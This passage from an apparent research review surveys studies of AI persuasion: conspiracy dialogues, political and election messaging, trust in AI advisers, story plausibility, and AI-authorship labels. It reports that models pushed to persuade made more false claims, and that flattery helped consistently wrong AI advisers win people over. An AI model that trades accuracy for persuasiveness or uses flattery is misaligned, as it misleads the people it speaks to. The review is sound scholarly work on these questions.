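Costello and colleagues then examined which strategies were associated with larger changes in belief. They had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 strategies, which they combined statistically into five groups. Scoring one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence was associated with an extra 4.9-point fall in belief, and scoring one standard deviation higher on citing sources and experts with an extra 3.2-point fall. Rapport (−0.1), stories (−1.1) and appeals to harm and empathy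 (−0.8) had no detectable link with belief change, although a more flexible analysis found a small negative link for harm and empathy. Participants who had changed their minds also mostly credited facts and logic, and seldom the AI's trustworthiness.

These links are correlations, and the AI may have found the most evidence against the theories that were easiest to refute. A bigger problem is that both views predict this failure. If an emotional appeal works only when it comes from a human, a machine's appeal to compassion should fail, and everyone in these experiments knew they were talking to a machine. Testing this explanation would require a person to make the same appeals. The stories were also mostly about false beliefs in general, whereas Marta describes what happened to her.

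Stories do better in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025). In late 2022, the researchers gave Americans short messages in favour of a public smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages, and ordinary people competing for a $100 prize wrote the rest. Compared with a neutral text, the AI messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For the assault weapons ban, the increases were 1.8 points with AI messages and 2.4 with human ones. The differences between AI and human messages could easily be due to chance.

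About 94% of readers assumed that a person had written the text, whether a person or an AI had written it. They thought the AI messages came from writers who were better informed, more logical, less angry and much less inclined to tell stories. They saw no detectable difference in warmth or authenticity, although software that scores authenticity from word choice gave the human messages 30.0 and the AI messages 7.5, and people wrote "I" far more often than the models did.

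The AI and human messages were similarly persuasive, but they seem to have worked in different ways. Bai and colleagues found signs that the AI messages benefited from seeming factual, logical and calm, and the human ones from seeming original. Such analyses cannot establish causes, and the models are now old. But if personal messages from amateurs persuaded people as much as logical messages from AI, the success of facts may partly reflect what AI is good at writing, and does not show that only facts persuade.

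### How much trust in the AI matters

In theory, distrust should matter a good deal when a reader can't check a fact. Suppose a man is 80% sure that the moon landings were fake, and a chatbot reports something that has an 80% chance of being so if they were real and a 20% chance if they were fake. If he is certain that the report is accurate, Bayes' rule takes him from 80% down to 50%. Now suppose he thinks there is a probability *q* that the chatbot would have made the claim regardless of the facts. The report is then

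*R* = [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.8] / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2]

times as likely if the landings were real. With *q* = 0, *R* is 4. With *q* = 0.5 it is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and his belief falls only to about 73%. With *q* = 1 it does not move.

Real people discounted the AI much less steeply than this. Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Each extra point of trust added about 2.1 points to the effect of the conversation. The effect was 14.1 points at average trust and 10.7 points at one standard deviation (about 1.6 points) below average. Average trust in the newest experiment was 4.3, so if the trend is linear, someone who gave the lowest rating would still move by 6 or 7 points.

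Perhaps people could judge some of the arguments for themselves. One of the AI's points was that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge, which anyone can look for in the photographs. Another was that a hoax would have needed thousands of people to keep quiet for 50 years. But nearly half of the AI's claims in the first experiment were specific facts, and only about 4% were pure reasoning. Participants probably accepted many of those facts without checking. General trust in AI is also a crude measure, since a reader may dislike AI companies and still trust a chatbot's figure for the temperature of burning jet fuel.

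In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. They led half of the participants to think they were talking to an AI, and the rest to think they were talking to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the description of the source nor a more human tone made a significant difference to these results.

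The disguise only partly worked. When people in the "expert" group later commented on the conversation, 45% clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the others wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The study also compared two respectable sources, with no equivalent of the *Pravda* that Hovland and Weiss used. Other researchers have found that a human source helps. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive under a human expert's name. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots weaken these beliefs despite being seen as AI, rather than because of it.

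Giving people reason to distrust the source did reduce persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

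Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had seen this warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more.

DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, so their study is better evidence on trust than a correlation with people's general attitudes. It suggests that distrust weakens a factual argument without coming close to cancelling it. The suspicion that reduced persuasion was that ChatGPT's information was slanted, not that ChatGPT didn't care about tax policy.

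### Facts in political persuasion

Political opinions involve values as well as facts, so they are a harder test. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models used one of eight strategies, chosen at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others included storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic conversation.

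Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving people by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to persuade. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the AI versions the researchers tested.

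The number of claims was not randomized, and a model that makes many claims may differ in other ways. Costello and colleagues' short replies also persuaded well with fewer claims. Perhaps having many facts helps more when the AI doesn't know the listener's objections. The political effects also faded faster, with 36% to 42% of the original change remaining after a month.

Elections give similar results. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. According to the paper, the models shifted preferences by more than video adverts usually do. They relied on relevant facts and evidence and used little sophisticated psychology. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, they were less than half as persuasive when the researchers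 took facts and evidence away. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which again suggests that an open attempt can succeed.

### Persuasive facts that are false

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from these conversations, mostly with an AI that could search the web and whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts, a 2025 version of GPT-4o made more claims, and the share that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%.

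They also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30% of them wrong. The average version made fewer than six claims and got 16% wrong.

Falsehood does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. That test was weak, because the instruction to invent raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims were not especially persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce more facts probably runs out of accurate ones and starts adding inaccurate ones.

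Lin and colleagues also found errors, and in all three countries the models made more of them when supporting right-wing candidates. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarizes the research as showing that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie.

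The evidence view needs qualifying, because people responded to specific, relevant statements that seemed factual, and many could not tell which were true. In Marta's case, a chatbot could invent the record of past floods, and this might help the appeal as much as a real record would.

### Whether trust follows reliability

Readers might still protect themselves by learning which sources to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the opening conversations, some participants had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong one. The last conversation showed how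 far people relied on an adviser with that record.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned quickly, following the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong AI 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and the two were about equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

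The questions were deliberately difficult. In a preliminary test, people got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than chance, so they had little knowledge to help them catch a bad argument. Advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Someone who knows her town's flood history may therefore spot a false figure that would fool a distant donor.

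The source also mattered. In the fourth experiment, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Jones and colleagues' results therefore only partly support the evidence view, since AI authorship was not a handicap but people did not simply weigh the arguments.

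This also makes the modest role of trust in the conspiracy experiments less reassuring. Low trust did not stop people from accepting good evidence, so it may not stop them from accepting bad evidence too. A charity's donors rarely get the kind of feedback that helped in these experiments, and they may hear nothing more about the embankment for years.

### Beliefs about facts and other kinds of persuasion

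Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so evidence can show that they are wrong, but many other attitudes are less open to evidence. The *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* explains that party loyalty, choice of candidate, prejudice and views on strongly moral issues often resist change, while views on less prominent policies are probably more flexible. Lin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In their study, PsyPost reports, an AI arguing for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points, more than the models achieved in the presidential race.

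Hackenburg and colleagues also guaranteed the AI an audience by paying people to take part. Participants could have left after two exchanges but stayed for about nine minutes on average, whereas someone may look at a fundraising letter for only a few seconds before throwing it away. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI in ordinary life.

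The charity is also asking for a donation, and most of these studies measured what people believed or which policy or candidate they supported, not whether they would give anything up. Marta's reader can accept that 300 homes were lost and that the embankment would work, and still not give £20, because many towns flood and she has no particular reason to care about this one. The charity tells her about the father on the roof to give her a reason.

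## The view that a moving story must also be believable

Marta's reader has a reason to care about the father on the roof only if she believes he could have been there. Suppose the letter says that water had filled the bedrooms by three in the morning, and two paragraphs later that Marta went back to her bedroom at four for dry blankets. The reader stops feeling sorry for the father and starts wondering how the blankets stayed dry. She would wonder even if she knew a human had written the letter, because the two details would still contradict each other.

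People who hold this view agree that stories can move readers in ways that a list of past floods can't, but they think too much drama can make a message less persuasive even as it moves readers more.

The communication scholar Walter Fisher proposed an influential version of this idea. According to the University of Minnesota's *Storytelling*, he thought people ask whether a story hangs together, which he called narrative coherence, and whether it rings true, which he called narrative fidelity. They ask much the same of true and invented stories, whether they are interviewing a job applicant or watching a film about a talking raccoon in space.

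Coherence involves more than avoiding contradictions. According to A First Look, a website about communication theory, people also notice when a narrator seems to have skipped an important detail or another likely explanation, and the ultimate test is whether the characters behave reliably. Marta's letter could pass all of these tests and still lack fidelity. If every neighbour in it is a hero and the insurer pays the next morning, the story is consistent but doesn't match readers' experience of neighbours and insurers.

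### How one detail can spoil a story

*Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008) explains why a small lapse might matter so much. Readers build mental models of the events so far, the characters and the story's world. The text leaves most of this out, so they fill the gaps with what they already know and assume that the story's world works like the real one unless something indicates otherwise. Each new event then has to fit these models. Busselle and Bilandzic compare this to building a railway under a moving train, where each new piece of track has to fit both the last piece and the track laid miles back.

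One of their examples is a police officer in 1960s East Berlin who answers a ringing mobile phone. Until then, the audience had probably not thought about phones. Now they have to work out whether they misunderstood the setting or the writer made a mistake, and while they do, they are no longer absorbed in the story.

The phone violates what Busselle and Bilandzic call external realism, the match between a story and the real world. Marta's blankets violate narrative realism, the consistency of a story with itself. Knowing that a story is invented does no similar damage, because it prepares people for a world with different rules. Readers will accept a dragon in a story about dragons. They could also accept a letter from 2050 as a storytelling device and object only to its claims about 2050.

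The model implies that realism matters mostly when it is missing. Busselle and Bilandzic draw on research suggesting that people believe what they read by default and need extra effort to disbelieve it. A reader therefore has little reason to think about how realistic a letter is until she reaches a detail that doesn't fit, which she can hardly avoid noticing. If that is right, a charity gains little by adding realistic touches to a letter that readers already believe, and can lose a lot through one implausible detail.

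Busselle and Bilandzic proposed that lapses in believability weaken persuasion, but did not test this. The studies they cite on people's thoughts while watching are correlational. Viewers who remembered having more critical thoughts during a programme later rated it as less realistic. The lapses may have put them off, or they may never have liked the programme.

### Absorption and counterargument

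*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defines transportation as a state in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the events of a story. Transportation could change beliefs in several ways. Readers may be less willing or able to argue with what they read, the story may feel like something they have lived through, and they may come to like a character and share her outlook.

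Green and Brock's questionnaire has 15 items, each scored from 1 to 7. Readers say, for example, whether they wanted to know how the story ended and whether their minds wandered. Most of the experiments used a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied, and telling readers that the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference. In the fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and beliefs consistent with the story weakened too. This is better evidence than the correlations that absorption affects beliefs.

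Plausibility is also linked to absorption, but it is harder to establish which causes the other. In one of the experiments, 69 readers looked for "false notes" in the story, and the more absorbed readers found fewer. Green (2004), in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, likewise found that absorbed readers saw a story as more realistic. False notes may break absorption, as Busselle and Bilandzic propose, but absorption may also stop people noticing false notes. If it does, a gripping letter could still persuade despite a mistake that would make a dull one fail.

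A story can also be plausible but false. Green and Brock describe earlier research in which readers accepted false claims from fiction, such as that mental illness is contagious. Appel and Richter (2007) suggest that fiction might change people's view of the world even when its information is blatantly false. Plausibility therefore depends on what the reader knows. Green found that people with relevant experience, such as those who knew a lot about American fraternities, were more absorbed in a story on the subject. A donor who has been through a flood may be Marta's most sympathetic reader and the most likely to notice the blankets.

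### Letters from 2050

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested emotional stories, written by GPT-4 as letters, on a subject where readers had reason to doubt the plot. They randomly assigned American parents with a child aged 15 or under to one of three groups. One group read a factual climate report set in 2050, and another read letters from a stranger living in 2050. Parents in the third group entered their child's name, age, gender and location, chose an avatar, and read letters from that child as an adult.

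Every group could read about a future in which the public had supported a package of climate policies, or one in which it had rejected them. The package included taxes on coal and oil, higher income tax and lower military spending. In the child's happy letter, the electric car costs almost nothing to run, butterflies fill a former dustbowl, and the wedding takes place under trees that did not exist in 2025. In the unhappy letter, the wedding has to move indoors because the air outside is bad.

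Parents then rated the two futures, their own feelings and their support for the policies. At the end they could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The main analysis covered the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures.

| | Factual report | Stranger's letters | Child's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| Support for the policies (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
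| Gave the bonus to charity | 46.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Likelihood of the good future (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.40 |
| Likelihood of the bad future (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.16 | 5.08 |

Both kinds of letter made parents feel more for people in 2050, by an estimated 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. Neither kind detectably changed donations or support for the policies, and hearing from their own child rather than a stranger made no detectable difference either. The letters also made the good future seem less likely to parents, by 0.42 points after the stranger's letters and 0.30 after the child's.

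Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that designers must balance emotional force with credibility and plausibility. They propose that showing people two contrasting futures may have made the good one seem less achievable.

The estimated effect of the stranger's letters on policy support is fairly precise. Its 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, so a useful effect is unlikely. However, average support was already 5.78 with the plain report, so many parents could not have raised their support much.

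For donations, however, the interval for the stranger's letters runs from a 2-point fall to a 9-point rise in the percentage of parents who gave. Powdthavee and colleagues had planned for 1,000 people per group and assumed that about 20% would donate. Each letter group had roughly half as many people as planned, and nearly half of all parents donated, which makes differences harder to detect. The study therefore had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true rise of five points. Because a rise of that size would be valuable, a charity shouldn't conclude from this experiment that such letters don't raise money.

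### Where the empathy went

How can empathy rise so much without any change in support? Powdthavee and colleagues explored this with a path model, which divides the total effect of a letter into routes. The route through empathy is the letter's effect on empathy multiplied by the link between empathy and support. Each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support, so for the stranger's letters

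0.63 × 0.52 ≈ +0.33.

The direct association, the part that the measured reactions don't account for, was −0.31. Adding the two parts gives +0.02, so they almost cancel out. For the child's letters, the sum is 0.54 × 0.52 − 0.31, or about −0.03. The measured totals were −0.01 and −0.05, and the small differences come from rounding and other paths in the model.

The −0.31 is what remains of the total effect after subtracting +0.33, the model's estimate for empathy. Because the total is about zero, the remainder has to be close to −0.33, whether or not something else, such as disbelief, lowered support.

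The 0.52 figure is also a doubtful measure of empathy's effect on support. It comes from comparing different parents, and parents who already worried about the climate probably felt more for future people and supported the policies more, with or without a letter. If each point of empathy added by a letter raises support by only 0.1, the effect through empathy is 0.06 and the remainder is −0.07, which is so small that it hardly needs an explanation.

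The same calculation gives a different result for donations. Each point of empathy was associated with about 5 percentage points more giving, so the stranger's letters should have added 0.63 × 5, or about 3 percentage points, through empathy. That equals the whole estimated rise, and the direct association was zero. If disbelief cancelled out empathy, it did so only for the policies. Perhaps planting a tree seems worthwhile even to someone who doubts that governments will ever agree on a carbon tax, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

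### What the likelihood ratings show

The fall in the likelihood of the good future is the most direct evidence for the plausibility explanation, but the route through it is short. Each extra point of likelihood went with 0.25 points more support, so for the stranger's letters it comes to

−0.42 × 0.25 ≈ −0.11.

The same letters also made the good future more attractive, raising its rating from 6.26 to 6.47 out of 7. At 0.62 points of support for each point of attractiveness, that increase would add about 0.13 points of support. These figures come from a separate model, so they don't fit exactly into the earlier sum, but they suggest that lower likelihood could do little more than offset the letters' extra appeal. Powdthavee and colleagues did not preregister this analysis. They ran it to explain a null result, which is reasonable but makes a chance pattern more likely.

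Another problem is that parents rated how likely each future was to happen, not whether the letter was believable. Readers who don't expect to win the lottery can still find a story about a lottery winner plausible.

Another possible explanation is that the unhappy letters reduced hope because they were plausible. They describe how fossil fuel companies ran misinformation campaigns, politicians weakened the taxes and developers blocked the efficiency rules. The factual report mentions little of this political history. Parents may have believed the letters and concluded that the policies had less chance than they had thought.

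The contrast between two futures can't explain the difference on its own, since parents given the factual report saw both futures too. A vivid contrast might still have more effect than a dry one. Researchers could test that by giving some people only the happy letter.

Powdthavee and colleagues did not ask about authenticity, trust or discomfort. They asked only the parents who received the child's letters how realistic the letter seemed, and the average was 4.55 out of 7, slightly above the middle of the scale. The study had no human-written letter for comparison, so it can't show whether a human writer would have done better. Powdthavee and colleagues also don't report telling parents that AI wrote the letters, though parents who typed in a child's name and received a letter from 2050 could probably guess that a computer was involved.

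Finally, the groups may no longer have been comparable in the main analysis. Of 3,000 recruits, 2,422 passed the quality checks, and the main analysis excluded those who hadn't opened both futures. That left 659 parents in the report group, 515 in the group given the stranger's letters and 480 in the group given the child's. The appendix doesn't give the number originally assigned to each group. If the groups were equal in size, about 807 parents in each passed the checks, and roughly 82% of the report group opened both futures, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter groups.

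Two long letters take longer to read than two lists of bullet points, so the parents who opened both letters may have been unusually patient or interested in the climate. The remaining groups had similar politics, income and education, but the researchers had not measured climate concern beforehand. If mostly less concerned parents dropped out of the letter group, the results overstate how well the letters worked. The exclusion rule was at least preregistered, so nobody chose it to suit the results.

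### Stories by machines and by people

In 2024, Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu compared AI-written stories with human ones directly. They took stories from published persuasion research and had ChatGPT write its own versions from descriptions of them. They varied the author label separately, so some people read a human story labelled as AI-written and others read an AI story labelled as human-written. According to their own account in Down To Earth, more than 2,000 people took part in total.

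Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality* reproduces the abstract of a study with three preregistered experiments. Readers argued less with the AI-written stories than with the human ones in two experiments, and equally with both in the other. They were less absorbed in the AI stories in one experiment and similarly absorbed in both kinds in two. Labeling a story as AI-written did more harm than AI authorship itself, since the label reduced absorption and story-consistent beliefs and increased counterarguing.

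The need for a believable story may not restrain AI more than it restrains human writers. Chu and Liu think that AI makes stories believable because it writes fluently and logically, but that it falls short on creativity and lived experience (University of Florida's *Chris Chu Co-Authors Article on AI-Generated vs. Human-Written Stories*). A chatbot may be less likely than a tired copywriter to include contradictory details, such as dry blankets in a flooded bedroom.

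Coherent prose also makes wrong content more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with advice from GPT-4o. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their accuracy. These explanations were short justifications, not stories with characters or a plot.

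In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) avoided relying on a handful of stories by asking 100 students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different topic, and giving ChatGPT the same topics. Then 380 people each read one of the 200 stories without learning who had written it. Absorption averaged 4.90 out of 7 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's, a small difference (*d* = 0.21). Readers enjoyed both sets equally and found them equally original.

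The difference seems to come from pronouns. Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' words and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. Pronouns statistically accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption. Perhaps readers are more easily absorbed in a story told from someone's point of view.

A charity could fix that by asking the chatbot to write in the first person, as in Powdthavee and colleagues' letters. The stories also came from GPT-3.5 in September 2023, and later models may write differently. Appel and colleagues measured absorption and enjoyment, not changes in belief.

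Authorship labels seem to produce larger differences in readers' responses than the texts themselves do. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that people were less absorbed in a contemporary short story when they believed AI had written it, and Appel and colleagues put the differences in this research at about *d* = 0.45. The effect was smaller for science fiction. On the plausibility view, this may be because readers don't expect science fiction authors to have experienced what they describe, but do wonder how a machine would know about everyday settings such as a kitchen.

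*AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) reports a similar result for speech. A human voice was more persuasive than an AI voice in correcting myths about COVID-19 vaccines, and its advantage was greatest when the message was a story. The speaker's perceived credibility did not explain that extra advantage. Only the speaker had changed, so the result fits the view that emotional messages need a human author better than the view that they need a believable plot.

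### More moving or more credible

If a message's plausibility and emotional force can vary separately, its most moving version need not be the most credible. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example. Its AI persuaders used Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how an informed person can influence a decision by choosing what to disclose. The persuader begins by admitting how often it might lie.

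Suppose a car salesman says there is an 80% chance he would call a bad car good. A buyer who thinks his car is equally likely to be good or bad then hears him call it good. By Bayes' rule, her estimate that it is good should rise from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. One version of He and colleagues' messages took the listener through explicit calculations like this, and another made the same case in everyday language.

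The version with calculations did best on logical credibility, and the plain-language version did best on emotional resonance. Which one persuaded more depended on the situation. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the probabilities and payoffs, it persuaded 98% of the time with calculations and 83% in plain language. When it had to work them out from the story, it persuaded 87% of the time with calculations and 96% in plain language.

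The study by He and colleagues also used human judges, but most of its listeners were AI models, and a model's willingness to buy a car is weak evidence of how a donor would respond. Neither version was a story like Marta's. The comparison shows that the two qualities can favour different wordings, but not that one has to come at the expense of the other.

Teigen and colleagues had GPT-4 write two arguments for Celunova, the fictional stomach drug, one using a story and the other using statistics. The story followed Maria, a teacher who could hardly work until her doctor prescribed the drug. When the argument carried a plain AI label, participants rated Robert's likelihood of taking it at 47.9 out of 100 after the story and 73.7 after the statistics.

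The story generally did worse than the statistical argument whoever the stated author was, and the difference depended on the author label only for political arguments. This fits an explanation based on the arguments' content better than one based on machine authorship. Maria's recovery is easy to believe, but it is one case, and she might have got better anyway. However, Teigen and colleagues had already found in a pilot test that the statistical arguments were stronger, so their study may have compared good arguments with weaker ones.

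### Stories that readers help to write

The most recent evidence is less favourable to the plausibility view. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in which some future event happens. People answer questions about their circumstances, and the system writes an opening from their answers and suggests short continuations as they type. They accepted only about 17% of the suggestions.

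In one experiment with 1,007 Americans, some participants wrote about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. Others either read an expert-written story about a girl cured by a new cancer treatment or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, used a cyberattack on satellites as its topic.

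Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by almost the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but the effects on attitudes differed widely. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing one raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and support for satellite security by 0.54. Compared with irrelevant writing, the increases were 0.10 (not significant) and 0.67.

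Implausibility doesn't explain this gap, because complaints about it were more common in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed more. Implausibility was the most common complaint there, accounting for 29 of 78 usable negative comments. One person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

The comparison is less damaging to the plausibility view than it looks. Only about a tenth of the writers (29 of 298) complained that the story was implausible, so the average could rise a good deal even if the story had no effect on any of them. Across both experiments, people who found the system more realistic also reported more supportive attitudes. This is only a correlation, but the plausibility view predicts it.

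Ashkinaze and colleagues think the results differed because people's opinions on science funding were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. Among people who knew little about science funding, the writing raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but it had almost no effect among the rest.

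The same explanation may apply to the letters from 2050. Most American parents have heard about climate change for years and have made up their minds, so even a completely believable letter could raise their empathy without changing their politics. Few people have a settled opinion on satellites, and the case of Marta's town is probably similar, since most donors have never thought about its embankment.

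The two systems also handled feelings differently. GPT-4's letters expressed emotions on behalf of a stranger or the reader's own child. Ashkinaze and colleagues' system did something similar at first, but early testers objected when it finished a sentence such as "I was..." with an emotion they didn't feel. The researchers then told it to stick to events and surroundings. In the finished stories, the AI mostly described settings such as kitchens and streets, while people added the worry and panic themselves. Perhaps because nobody had to judge whether the feeling was real, participants' general opinion of AI made no detectable difference to the results.

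Details were still risky. The 14-month wait was the second most common thing people praised about the science-funding story and the second most common thing they complained about. It made the consequences concrete but also gave readers a specific claim to reject. Some thought no cancer patient would wait that long, while others believed the wait but not that funding cuts had caused it.

Personal details are especially risky because readers know their own lives better than any author does. Two people in the satellite experiment said that the system had added things that weren't true, including a phone call to an aunt who had died. A charity might want a chatbot to tell each donor's story as if the river had reached her front door, but it would first need to find out which donors live too high up for that to be believable.

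## Does an AI label change minds or only ratings?

If the charity lets a chatbot write to its donors, it may also have to tell them that AI wrote the letter. Donors might then think less of the letter, or it might be less likely to persuade them to support the embankment. With AI labels, ratings often fall while persuasion stays the same, at least when the message is a factual argument. By contrast, both fell when Hovland and Weiss put *Pravda*'s name on an article.

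### One message, three labels

The most direct test comes from Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, showed them a message arguing for it, and then asked again. Few people have firm views on these policies, which included letting colleges pay student-athletes. Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o write all the messages in June 2024, relying on evidence and expert endorsements, and corrected its factual errors by hand.

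Some participants read that the information came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others read that it came from a human policy expert with the same training, and the rest saw no author. Support rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no detectable difference to that increase. The AI label changed the effect by +0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels also did not detectably change how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it.

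Disbelief in the labels can't explain the result, because 92.0% of the people who saw an AI or human label believed it. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

When Gallegos and colleagues excluded the 86 people who didn't believe their label, the human label's advantage grew to 1.82 points and just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .063). This could be the better estimate, since a label is unlikely to work on someone who thinks it is false. But it could also be biased, because the exclusion removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. Readers who found the argument weak may have concluded that no expert wrote it, and dropping them would make the human label look more effective than it is.

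Older participants responded 3.13 points less to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers examined five characteristics, including age, and this result only narrowly survived a correction for testing all five (*p* = .044). A charity with mostly retired donors would want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

The word "expert" is a bigger worry because it may have given the AI some authority that a plain notice would not, in which case the experiment understates the effect of an ordinary label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment used a plain notice and had a better method for interpreting a result near zero.

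### How to show that a label does almost nothing

Equivalence testing can help researchers tell whether a label has almost no effect or the study was too small to detect its effect. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about, then test whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger in both directions.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treated any effect smaller than 3.7 points out of 100, or 0.15 standard deviations, as practically equivalent to no effect. They first tested the hypothesis that the label reduces persuasion by at least 3.7 points, then the hypothesis that it increases persuasion by at least that much. They could call the label practically equivalent to no label only if they rejected both hypotheses.

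The 90% interval for the label's effect, from −1.97 to 2.08 points, extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate of 0.06. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one repetition of the study to the next, and here it is 4.05 / (2 × 1.645), or 1.23. The distances from the estimate to the two limits are therefore

(0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 = 3.06 and (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 = 2.96

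standard errors. Each has to exceed 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and both do so easily. The smaller distance corresponds to a *p*-value of about .002, which is the figure the paper reports.

The conclusion depends on the chosen limit. The unlabelled chatbot moved people by 12.6 points, so a loss of 3.7 points would be 29% of the effect, and a campaign might well mind losing that much. But the interval is narrower than the limits and rules out a loss of more than about 2 points, or 16% of the effect.

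Gallegos and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their intervals allow a rough one. They designed their study to detect a 3-point difference, so 3 points is a reasonable limit for equivalence, and the standard error for both comparisons is about 0.94. By this test, the AI label is equivalent to no label (the difference is 3.1 standard errors from the nearer limit) and to the human label (2.1). Without the people who doubted their label, the difference between the AI and human labels is only 1.2 standard errors from the limit, which is too close to show equivalence. The data from the remaining participants neither establish an advantage for the human expert nor rule one out.

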